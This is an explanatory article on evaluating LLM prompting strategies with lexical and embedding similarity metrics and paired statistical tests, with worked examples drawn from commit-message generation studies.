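# Comparing prompting strategies for generated text with several similarity metrics and paired significance tests

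## What does it mean to compare prompting strategies by similarity to a reference?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text in response to an input, called the prompt. A prompting strategy is a fixed way of building the prompt from a request, such as giving the instruction alone or adding worked examples, background documents, or a directive to reason before answering. To find out which strategy gives better text, researchers usually have one model generate a text under each strategy, then compute how closely each result resembles a text that a person wrote for the same purpose. The human-written text is the reference, and a similarity metric is the rule for computing a single number from a generated text and its reference.

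Nearly all research on text generation scores text by formula. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that about 95% used automatic metrics. BLEU and ROUGE, two older metrics that count the words and word sequences a text shares with its reference, are still among the main ones.

### One study from start to finish

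Commit messages are a convenient case. When programmers change a project's code, version-control software such as Git records the change as a commit and requires a short note explaining it. The line-by-line record of what changed is the diff. *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example in which the diff replaces a call to `json.toString()` with `json.encode()`, and the programmer's message reads "Update API usage: JSON encode should call encode()". In a study, the diff becomes the input and the programmer's message becomes the reference. Open-source projects contain huge numbers of these pairs, so researchers can get references with almost no extra work.

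Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction and the diff, with no examples. Few-shot prompting adds several example diffs with their messages. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate reasoning before the answer. For code summaries, *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) gives the wording "Reason step-by-step about what the code does". Researchers can also add context, such as the bug report behind a change, or search a project's history for similar changes to use as examples.

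Each of these names covers a family of prompts. Wu and colleagues varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores peaked at 16 and dropped markedly at 128, so a result for "few-shot prompting" applies only to the number of examples tested and the way they were chosen. Zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompting have also become harder to distinguish. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) notes that current models produce step-by-step answers without being asked. According to a table of earlier findings in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Meincke and colleagues (2025) found that chain-of-thought prompts help models without built-in reasoning but have a negligible benefit for dedicated reasoning models. A comparison of the two strategies therefore means little unless researchers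 also report the model's reasoning settings.

Ren, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information*, ran a study with the usual layout. They drew 1,061 commits from six open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation. Every commit had a linked issue, meaning the bug report or feature request that lay behind the change. For each commit they built four prompts:

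- the diff alone;
- the diff and the issue;
- the diff, the issue and the most similar earlier commit from the same project, including its message;
- the diff and a structured summary of the issue.

They sent every prompt to two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each with reasoning switched off and on, and held the other settings constant. (Even the diff-only prompt contains a sample message, to fix the output format, so it is not zero-shot in the strictest sense.) They then scored each generated message against the programmer's own with five metrics. BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and CIDEr work on words and word sequences, while SBERT-Cos compares vectors that a neural network computes from whole sentences. For a single model setting this comes to 4,244 messages and 21,220 scores. Readers of the paper see those scores in condensed form, here for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort:

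| Prompt | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr | SBERT-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | 15.62 | 27.81 | 28.98 | 11.05 | 59.69 |
| Diff and issue | 18.68 | 32.79 | 34.17 | 14.06 | 63.89 |
| Diff, issue and past commit | 24.52 | 38.01 | 39.50 | 19.85 | 66.29 |
| Diff and issue summary | 17.52 | 31.12 | 32.63 | 12.71 | 62.46 |

Scores can be compared between strategies on the same metric (down a column), but not between metrics (along a row). The same message can score 64 on SBERT-Cos and 19 on BLEU, because a given number doesn't indicate the same degree of similarity on both metrics.

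Statistical analysis needs the uncondensed table, in which every score carries four labels. Write Y(s, p, i, m) for the score of strategy s in project p on item i under metric m, where an item is one commit. The paired difference between two strategies is then

D(p, i, m) = Y(few-shot, p, i, m) − Y(zero-shot, p, i, m),

with project, item and metric the same on both sides. A fragment with invented numbers shows the arithmetic:

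| Project | Commit | Metric | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | BLEU | 12 | 20 | +8 |
| A | 1 | SBERT-Cos | 61 | 64 | +3 |
| A | 2 | BLEU | 30 | 25 | −5 |
| A | 2 | SBERT-Cos | 70 | 71 | +1 |
| B | 1 | BLEU | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| B | 1 | SBERT-Cos | 55 | 52 | −3 |

Pairing removes a large source of noise. Some commits score low under every strategy, perhaps because the change is sprawling or because the programmer wrote an unusual message. Subtracting one strategy's score from the other's on the same commit cancels whatever affects both equally. The same reasoning applies to human ratings. *CAMGen* (2026), another study of commit messages, estimated uncertainty by resampling its 50 rated commits 50,000 times, always keeping the ratings of all methods for one commit together.

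Researchers can also average the differences within each project and treat the project as the unit. In the fragment, the mean BLEU difference is +3 over the three commits but +3.75 over the two projects (+1.5 for A, +6 for B). The choice affects more than the average because commits from one project tend to resemble each other.

### From a difference to a statistical claim

A mean difference of +3 over three commits does not show that one strategy is better, because a few lucky items could produce it. Statistical tests start from a null hypothesis, here that the two strategies do not differ and the paired differences scatter around zero by chance. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Suppose few-shot prompting scores higher on nine of ten unrelated commits. If both strategies were equally likely to score higher on each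 commit, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time, so p is about 0.02. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this probability holds only if every other assumption behind the calculation is correct, as well as the null hypothesis. One of those assumptions is that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. This is a serious condition in a study with five metrics, because there are five p-values to choose from.

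An effect size measures how large a difference is. In the study by Ren and colleagues, adding the issue raised GPT-5.5's BLEU score by 3.06 points at high reasoning effort, which is an effect size in the metric's own units. Statistical significance also depends on the number of commits. A difference of a tenth of a point, which no reader of commit messages would notice, can be significant if there are enough commits, and a difference that readers would welcome can fail to reach significance if there are few.

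A confidence interval combines an estimate with its uncertainty. Roughly, a 95% interval contains all the effect sizes that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. An interval from 0.1 to 6 BLEU points and one from 2.9 to 3.2 both exclude zero, but with the first, the gain could be trivial or large. Over many valid uses of the procedure, 95% of such intervals contain the true value, which is different from a 95% probability that one particular interval contains it.

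People persistently misread these quantities. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found errors in every group. A common error was to treat the p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true. Presenting estimates with confidence intervals reduced some mistakes, but error rates stayed high. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing models or tools using inferential statistics with effect sizes rather than differences in means alone.

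### Why similarity stands in for quality

Researchers can test model-generated program code by running it. A common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes the tests for the task. Baltes and colleagues point out that measures like this require a yes-or-no judgment of correctness, so they don't suit open-ended text such as code comments, where many different outputs are valid.

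Commit messages have the same problem. For the change from `toString()` to `encode()`, a message such as "Serialize the JSON options with the proper method" would serve a later reader about as well as the programmer's own, though the two share hardly any words. A test suite can't verify either message. The problem also arises outside software. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares free-text legal answers with expert-written ones and warns that BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, a metric built on a neural network, measure resemblance to the reference, not legal validity. More references per item would help, but *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) notes that a limited number can hardly cover the possible outputs in open-ended tasks.

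Similarity is a reasonable stand-in for quality to the extent that the references are good and that good texts resemble them. Both conditions can fail. Tian and colleagues, cited by Ren and colleagues, found that around 44% of commit messages lack information on what changed or why. Ren and colleagues also had two evaluators rate messages for 50 commits on a five-point scale, without knowing where each message came from. The programmers' messages averaged 3.68 for clarity and 4.01 for correctness, below all sixteen combinations of model setting and prompt, and 3.18 for completeness, below fourteen of the sixteen. When the reference is the weaker text, a model can score lower by writing a better one. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes a similar result in news and document summarization. In a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of GPT-3, an early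 large language model, while reference-based metrics rated them lower.

### Three inferences in one conclusion

To conclude from a table of similarity scores that few-shot prompting gives better commit messages, a researcher has to infer quality from similarity, generalize from a sample to a wider population, and draw one verdict from several metrics. Any of these steps can be wrong even if the other two are right.

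In the study by Ren and colleagues, adding a similar past commit to a prompt containing the diff and issue raised similarity scores but lowered human ratings of quality. All five metrics rose and all three human ratings fell in each of the four model settings. For GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, BLEU rose from 18.68 to 24.52, while clarity fell from 4.53 to 4.23 and completeness from 3.49 to 3.13. Ren and colleagues suggest that the old commit may bring in irrelevant detail or draw attention away from the current change. It probably also supplies the project's usual phrasing, which would bring a message closer to the reference without making it more informative. The same two people rated the same 50 commits throughout, so the twelve declines are far from independent. Still, a significance test on the BLEU scores could not have revealed the drop in ratings, because it tests only BLEU.

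It is also difficult to generalize from the sample. Ren and colleagues chose their sample sizes for a 5% margin of error within each programming language, but all their Scala commits come from one project, Spark, and all their Java commits from another, Camel. A few hundred commits can describe Spark well, but they support a claim about Scala projects in general only if Spark is typical. The sample was also drawn from a filtered set of commits. The researchers required a usable linked issue and removed issues whose titles nearly repeated the commit message, which left 47,664 of 249,830 commits, about 19%.

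Drawing one conclusion from several metrics is easy when they all agree, but they often do not. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-Turbo with DeepSeek-V2-Chat on a large benchmark of commits. DeepSeek-V2-Chat was ahead on BLEU (18.05 to 18.04) and CIDEr (1.14 to 1.13), while GPT-3.5-Turbo was ahead on METEOR (16.11 to 15.95) and ROUGE-L (25.21 to 25.02). The margins are tiny, and Wu and colleagues sensibly call the two models comparable. If the margins had been wide, they would have needed a rule for choosing between the models. They could have required every metric to agree, accepted a difference on any one metric after correcting for the number of tests, or relied on a single metric. Researchers have to choose such a rule before they see the scores. A researcher who settles on BLEU afterward has had several chances to find a winner, so the p-value for BLEU no longer has its usual meaning.

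## How does each similarity metric turn two texts into a number?

BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr are called lexical metrics because they count shared words. BERTScore and SBERT-Cos are embedding metrics, which compare vectors (long lists of numbers) from a neural network. An invented example makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose an engineer has written the reference "The valve closes when pressure exceeds 5 bar", and two prompting strategies produce these texts:

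- Text A: "The valve opens when pressure exceeds 5 bar"
- Text B: "Above 5 bar the valve shuts"

Text A is dangerously wrong and text B is right. The calculations below ignore capitalization and treat each word or number as one token, the unit that a metric counts.

### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU comes from machine translation and starts from precision, the share of the generated text that also occurs in the reference. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens, usually for every n from 1 to 4:

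pₙ = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the generated text

An n-gram can match only as often as it occurs in the reference. This rule, known as clipping, stops a text like "the the the the" from getting four matches out of four when the reference contains one "the". BLEU-4 then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

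BP is 1 if the generated text is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c is the generated text's length. BP lowers the score of very short texts, such as the single word "valve", which has perfect word precision if the reference contains it.

Text A matches 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.125 and its fourth root is 0.59. Text A is as long as the reference, so its BLEU-4 score is 0.59. Text B matches 4 of 6 words ("5", "bar", "the", "valve") and 2 of 5 pairs, but no triples or four-word sequences. One zero makes the product zero, so Text B scores 0, as an unrelated sentence would.

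Smoothing methods replace such zeros with small positive values. A common method adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of p₂, p₃ and p₄. This raises B's score from zero to 0.26 (after a brevity penalty of 0.72) and A's to 0.66, so A still ranks higher.

ROUGE comes from summarization, where omissions matter, so it started from recall: the share of the reference that the generated text covers. ROUGE-N divides the matching n-grams by all n-grams in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives both in this recall form. Many studies instead report F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

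F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), where for ROUGE-L, P = LCS ÷ c and R = LCS ÷ r

Text A keeps seven of the eight reference words in order, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.875. Text B reverses the order of the two halves, so its longest common subsequence with the reference is only two words, either "the valve" or "5 bar". Its precision is 2/6, its recall 2/8 and its F1 0.286.

Any other one-word substitution in the same place would have given text A the same score. With "shuts" instead of "opens", it would be a perfect paraphrase and still score 0.875. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) illustrates this with four constructed pairs of sequences that have identical ROUGE scores but differ in meaning to different degrees.

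### METEOR, CIDEr and chrF

METEOR pairs up the individual words of the two texts. If it finds no exact match for a word, it accepts a shared stem ("running" and "run") or a listed synonym. It then combines precision and recall and subtracts a penalty for scrambled order. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (2025) gives the general formula, with a parameter β that sets the weight of recall. The original version of the metric corresponds to β = 3:

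METEOR = F × (1 − penalty), where F = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P) and penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matches)³

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Text A has seven matches in two chunks and scores 0.86. Text B has five matches in two chunks, including "shuts" and "closes", which match through the synonym list, and scores 0.62. Without the synonym match, text B would score 0.48.

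CIDEr was developed for image captions. It gives each n-gram a weight that depends on how rare the n-gram is among all the references in the test set:

weight = count in the text × log(number of items ÷ number of items whose references contain the n-gram)

CIDEr treats the weights for each text as a vector and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if the texts share no n-grams. CIDEr repeats this for n from 1 to 4 and averages the results. Some implementations multiply the average by 10, and a common variant, CIDEr-D, adds clipping and a length penalty.

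Nobody can compute CIDEr for the valve sentences alone, because the score depends on what the other references contain. If every n-gram had equal weight, A would score 0.62 and B 0.23. In a manual where nearly every sentence mentions valves and pressure, those words would have weights near zero, and the difference between "opens" and "closes" would lower A's score much more.

The last lexical metric, chrF, compares sequences of characters rather than words. It therefore gives partial credit when one text has "closed" and the other has "closes", which makes it less sensitive to word endings and to how software splits text into words.

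| Metric | Text A (wrong) | Text B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4, no smoothing | 0.59 | 0 |
| BLEU-4, add-one smoothing from p₂ | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| METEOR | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| CIDEr with equal weights | 0.62 | 0.23 |

All seven rows favour the wrong text. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they all count the same shared words.

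### BERTScore and sentence cosine similarity

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give an example of the problem that embedding metrics address. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity, in four steps:

1. A tokenizer splits both texts into words or pieces of words.
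2. A pretrained neural network, such as BERT or RoBERTa, computes a vector for each token. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bar" in a sentence about pressure gets a different vector from "bar" in a sentence about drinks.
3. For each token in one text, the metric finds the token in the other text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with it. Several tokens may share the same partner.
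4. Averaging these maxima over the reference tokens gives recall, and averaging them over the generated tokens gives precision.

With x for the reference, y for the generated text and |x| and |y| for their numbers of tokens:

R = (1/|x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

BERTScore F1 combines the two as before. An optional setting weights each token by its rarity in the references, much as CIDEr does.

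Sentence cosine similarity is the cosine of two vectors, one for each whole text. A network produces each vector, often by averaging the token vectors. Sentence-BERT (SBERT) and similar models are further trained on sentence pairs to make this cosine informative. Because one vector represents the entire text, a missing condition or a changed number may hardly affect it. Vázquez and Torres (2026), in *Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks*, found that embedding metrics often missed omissions that metrics trained on human ratings could detect.

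### Synonyms, antonyms and negation

For the valve sentences, an embedding metric should raise text B's score, because the vectors for "shuts" and "closes" are likely to be close and word order matters less than it does for ROUGE-L. It is much less likely to lower text A's score, because networks learn word vectors from the contexts in which words occur, and "opens" and "closes" describe valves in the same contexts. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, ran into this problem while building a graph of Turkish synonyms from 15 million terms. Embeddings could not reliably separate synonyms from antonyms, and raising the similarity threshold often failed to keep opposites apart, so they trained a separate classifier to distinguish them.

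Cosine similarity also handles negation poorly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence stating that funding "may be available" with two edited versions. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96, while negating the sentence gives 0.98, so the version with the opposite meaning scores as more similar.

Frias (2026) argues in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that people usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two but restate it by changing most of the words, so a cosine that mainly follows wording will rate reversals above restatements. To test this more carefully, Frias wrote four variants of each of 20 starting sentences, so that each meaning (kept or reversed) occurred with both close and distant wording, and scored the pairs with nine configurations of embedding models.

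The results use AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. Guessing gives 0.5. When Frias compared reversals worded much like the original with restatements worded very differently, AUROC was at most 0.04 for every configuration on both tasks. With wording held equal, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. On full reversals versus paraphrases with equally high word overlap, the two best models reached 0.79 to 0.90. Some embeddings therefore contain information about meaning, but differences in wording can outweigh it.

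The valve sentences are the unfavourable kind. The reference and text A share seven of their nine different words, while the reference and text B share four of ten. A sentence cosine may well score A higher, although the gap in wording is smaller than in Frias's material, where the restatements shared only about 6% of their words with the original. The evidence is also limited because each combination of task, meaning and wording has ten pairs, one person annotated them, and Frias tested sentence cosines rather than BERTScore.

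Frias also checked a deployed tool meant to flag rewrites that changed an instruction. It flagged none of 56 harmful changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The tool's scores were least informative for changed quantities and for obligations weakened from "must" to "should". This matters when comparing prompts for writing software requirements, because a requirement's meaning can depend on a quantity or on the choice between "must" and "should".

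*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an encoder on synthetic examples of negation and hedging considerably improved its results on negation benchmarks, while its general performance stayed comparable. A study that uses an encoder without such training needs a separate check for reversed meanings.

### Length, formatting and project vocabulary

Prompting strategies affect a text's length and format as well as its content. A model that has seen three short examples tends to write short messages, while a model given only an instruction may add explanations or a heading. These changes affect each metric's score differently.

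A third text repeats the reference exactly and then adds eight words, "which protects the downstream pipe from sudden damage". Its ROUGE-L recall is 1.00 because it contains the whole reference. It scores 0.91 on METEOR, which weights recall more than precision, 0.67 on ROUGE-L F1, and 0.44 on BLEU-4. A researcher comparing a wordy strategy with a terse one can therefore find a large or a negligible length effect depending on the metric, even when the extra words are true and useful.

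Common implementations of unsmoothed BLEU-4 give "Fix memory leak" a score of zero even if the reference is identical, because the text contains no four-word sequence. Commit messages are often this short, so the choice of smoothing is especially important for them.

Extra material mostly lowers BERTScore precision and missing material mostly lowers recall, but the changes are small because almost every token has a fairly similar match in the other text. Sentence cosine can change more than BERTScore when the texts are short. In *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, Chokshi (2026) observed that small differences between short, structured answers changed the cosine considerably while BERTScore stayed steady. Many encoders cut off their input after a fixed number of tokens, often 512 or fewer, so the end of a long text may not affect the score.

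Formatting affects lexical metrics most. If a program splits text only at spaces, "bar." with a full stop is a different token from "bar". Adding the full stop to an otherwise perfect copy of the valve sentence lowers BLEU-4 from 1.00 to 0.84, unless the program removes punctuation first. Labels such as "Commit message:", bullet points and quotation marks have similar effects. Few-shot examples teach a model to leave these out, so part of a few-shot gain may come from formatting. Researchers can check this by cleaning all outputs with the same script and scoring them again.

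Copied vocabulary is harder to remove. Suppose every message in a project begins with "Pump controller:". Adding this prefix to both the reference and text B raises B's ROUGE-L from 0.29 to 0.44, although B is no more informative about the valve. An example from the project's history gives the model such phrases to copy. CIDEr gives no weight to n-grams that occur in every reference, so it could discount these phrases. But if the test set pools many projects, a phrase that one project uses constantly is rare overall, and CIDEr gives it a high weight.

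This may be part of what happened when Ren and colleagues added a similar past commit to the prompt and human ratings fell. For GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, CIDEr rose by 41% and BLEU by 31%, but SBERT-Cos rose by only 4%. The pattern fits copied phrasing, but it is weak evidence because a percentage change depends on the lowest score a metric gives in practice.

### Scales and thresholds

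Chokshi's experiment gives a convenient view of several scales at once. It compared GPT-4o-mini's answers to 1,242 original prompts with its answers to shortened versions. A control condition left the prompts almost unchanged, and the most aggressive condition removed about 40% of their tokens. The similarity scores are averages over all prompts, with the answer to the original prompt as the reference:

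| Metric | Almost unchanged prompt | Heavily shortened prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.802 | 0.157 | 0.645 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.859 | 0.281 | 0.578 |
| Sentence cosine | 0.972 | 0.728 | 0.244 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.978 | 0.876 | 0.102 |

The same change in the answers lowered a metric of wording by 0.645 and BERTScore, which measures meaning, by 0.102. BERTScore values fall in a narrow part of their nominal range, so these drops don't show that the wording changed six times as much as the meaning.

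In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer 11,515 recent questions from Reddit. One of the models also wrote the reference answers by summarizing users' replies. Average cosine similarity ranged from 99.10% to 99.51% across the models, while BLEU-1, which matches only single words, ranged from 0.57% to 7.58%. Krishnappa and colleagues call this gap of more than 90 points a "semantic-lexical paradox" and conclude that the models preserve meaning through extensive paraphrasing.

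The paper's own examples suggest a less interesting explanation, which is that the cosine is high even when the content differs. When asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, a model named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The reference mentioned the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and several other cases, but not Earhart. The cosine was 99.52%, slightly above the best model's average. In another case, the model listed words like "hello", "thanks" and "deadline", while the reference described the kinds of reply that people had given. That pair scored 97.95%. If texts with such different content score about 98% or more, an average of 99% can't establish that meaning was preserved.

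The encoder is the likely cause. Krishnappa and colleagues averaged the token vectors of RoBERTa-large, a general language model that lacks the sentence-pair training SBERT models receive. Ren and colleagues used an SBERT model and got cosines of about 60 to 66 for commit messages. A low BLEU-1 score is also an unreliable measure of paraphrasing, because BLEU penalizes answers shorter than their reference. The Earhart answer has 15 words and its reference, as printed, has 39, so the brevity penalty alone would cap its BLEU score at about 20%, even if every word matched.

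BERTScore has the same problem in a milder form, and its developers provide a correction. A note on PyPI's *BERTScore* page, where users download the software, warns that with RoBERTa models good and bad examples get very similar numbers. To find out what unrelated text scores, Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences from the web for each language and network and took the average, b. They then rescaled:

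rescaled score = (score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

A score equal to the random-pair average becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. The *bert-score 0.3.13* documentation gives an example in which a RoBERTa-large F1 of 0.9593 becomes 0.7590. Solving the formula for b gives about 0.831, which is the average BERTScore for two unrelated English sentences with this network. BLEU for such pairs is around zero.

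The models in the Reddit study had BERTScores between 0.833 and 0.848, also with RoBERTa-large. If the study used the package's default layer, those scores rescale to between 0.01 and 0.10. The Earhart answer, at 0.823, falls just below the average for unrelated sentences. This comparison is rough because forum answers and summaries differ from random web sentences in length and style, but it leaves little support for reading 84% as high agreement in meaning.

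A metric with a narrow range can still be useful for comparison. The best and worst models differed by only 1.54 BERTScore points, but this was 0.91 standard deviations, which is conventionally a large effect. Rescaling would increase the difference to about nine points without changing the order of any two texts or the result of a paired test, because it multiplies every paired difference by the same factor.

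Similarity scores are safer for ranking options than for judging them against fixed thresholds. Khan and Filkov (2026), in *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability*, compared prompting strategies for extracting recommendations from research papers. Citing earlier studies, they treat a BERTScore above 0.6, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L above 0.4, and METEOR above 0.5 as signs of very good performance. With RoBERTa-large, unrelated sentences average a BERTScore far above 0.6, so practically any English text would pass. Khan and Filkov used BERT-base-uncased, a smaller network with its own baseline, where 0.6 may be harder to reach. They also note that no universal threshold exists, and they use the scores only to rank their options.

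Other studies use different cut-offs. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) counts an answer as correct above a BERTScore of 0.8, which was chosen because it agreed with human raters on that study's data. Chokshi treats texts scoring below 0.85 as meaningfully different and those scoring above 0.95 as essentially equivalent. These cut-offs cannot all apply to one scale. Frias found that the best cut-off for a single encoder could shift by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how similarly the two texts were worded, so even a tuned cut-off may fail on new material.

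To judge whether a score is high, a researcher can compare it with baseline scores from the same project. Scoring each generated text against the reference for a different, randomly chosen item gives a floor. If an item has two human-written references, scoring one against the other gives a rough idea of what a good text can achieve. An average of 0.85 is easier to interpret alongside a floor of 0.83 than with a label such as "very good".

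### One name, several metrics

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, showed how little the name "BLEU" determines. They collected six versions of the metric from published work on code summarization, the task of describing a piece of code in a sentence, and applied all six to the output of five models. The models predate today's prompted language models, but the BLEU formula is the same. Here are the results for three of the models on one set of Java code:

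| Version | Level and smoothing | CodeNN | Deepcom | Astattgru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-DM | Sentence, zeros left out | 51.98 | 40.18 | 50.87 |
| BLEU-DC | Sentence, smoothing method 4 | 36.50 | 24.46 | 35.77 |
| BLEU-NCS | Sentence, add one to all pₙ | 33.78 | 22.26 | 32.64 |
| BLEU-CN | Sentence, add one from p₂ | 33.07 | 21.18 | 31.98 |
| BLEU-RC | Sentence, tiny constants added | 26.32 | 13.74 | 25.87 |
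| BLEU-FC | Corpus, no smoothing | 26.04 | 12.14 | 27.11 |

The same Deepcom summaries score anywhere from 12.14 to 40.18, depending on the version of BLEU. The ranking is more stable. Deepcom is last under all six versions, and the only reversal is between CodeNN and Astattgru, whose scores are always close. Astattgru leads on BLEU-FC and CodeNN on the other five. Comparing two strategies with the same version of BLEU is therefore much safer than comparing a new score with one from another paper. Astattgru beats Deepcom whenever both are scored with the same version, but Deepcom's original paper reported 38.17 and Astattgru's reported 19.61, which makes Deepcom look about twice as good.

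The episode also discredits a published guide to BLEU scores that Shi and colleagues reproduce. In that guide, scores of 10 to 19 mean the gist is hard to get, and scores of 30 to 40 mean the translation is understandable to good. Deepcom's summaries would fall in both categories. GPT-5.5's diff-only commit messages would fall in the lower category, although raters found them clearer than the programmers' own.

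The variation comes partly from the level of calculation. Sentence-level BLEU scores each text and averages the results. Corpus-level BLEU adds up the matches and totals over all texts, then applies the formula once, so long texts count for more. For the two valve sentences, the sentence-level average is 0.30 and the corpus-level score is 0.37. A paired test over items needs a score for each item, so researchers who run one have to use sentence-level BLEU, where smoothing matters most.

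Software errors can also change BLEU scores. Shi and colleagues scored CodeNN's output with several releases of NLTK, a popular language-processing library. BLEU-DM fell from 51.98 to 26.32 after version 3.2, because the old code silently dropped zero precisions from the mean. BLEU-DC rose from 36.50 to 42.39 in version 3.5, whose faulty code could produce precisions above 700% for texts of fewer than five words. It then fell to 28.35 in version 3.6, which includes a correction from Shi and colleagues.

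ROUGE scores also depend on the software used. *CiteBench* (2022) reports that switching from one ROUGE package to another raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points, mainly because the second package reduces words to their stems by default. For comparison, adding the linked issue to the prompt raised ROUGE-L by 5 points in the study by Ren and colleagues. *Macquarie University at BioASQ 6b* (2018) also reports lower ROUGE scores from Python software than from the original Perl program. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) identifies users' own tokenization of the references as the main reason BLEU scores from different papers are incompatible, and recommends leaving tokenization to the metric's software.

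BERTScore's software produces a line that records the network, the layer that supplied the vectors, whether rare words had extra weight, the software versions and any rescaling. In the example from *bert-score 0.3.13*, the network is RoBERTa-large and the vectors come from layer 17. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) prints such a line for a different network, DeBERTa, and layer 40, but a table would label both results "BERTScore".

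Readers need the following details to interpret or reproduce a score:

- for every metric, the software package and version, and any cleaning of the texts beforehand;
- for BLEU, the tokenizer, treatment of capital letters, largest n, sentence or corpus level, and smoothing method;
- for ROUGE, the variant, whether the figure is recall or F1, and whether the software stems words;
- for METEOR, the version and the synonym resource;
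- for CIDEr, the variant, any multiplier, and the set of references that determines the weights;
- for BERTScore, the full settings line;
- for sentence cosine, the exact embedding model, how it combines token vectors, and its length limit.

The multiplier is easy to overlook. Ren and colleagues report CIDEr scores of 11 to 20 for commit messages, whereas Wu and colleagues report about 1.1, although the two studies' BLEU scores are in a similar range. Much of that difference probably comes from how each study scales CIDEr.

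## Which metrics deserve a place in the comparison?

Researchers validate a similarity metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same texts. The usual summary is a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Spearman's coefficient correlates the two sets of ranks. Kendall's is based on pairs of texts:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

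If there are no ties, a Kendall coefficient of 0.30 means that the metric and the raters order 65% of pairs the same way, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Single texts and whole systems

A single-text correlation uses one score and one rating per text. For a system-level correlation, researchers average the scores and ratings of each system (a model or a prompting strategy), then correlate the averages. System-level correlations are usually higher, as several studies cited in *The illusion of a perfect metric* found, because averaging reduces random error.

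A hypothetical example shows how much more strongly a metric can correlate with quality across system averages than across individual texts. Suppose that quality varies among one system's texts with a standard deviation of 1, and that the metric adds random error with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation across that system's texts is 1 ÷ √(1² + 3²), or about 0.32. Averaging over 400 texts reduces the standard deviation of the error to 3 ÷ √400 = 0.15. If average quality differs between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5, the system-level correlation is about 0.96.

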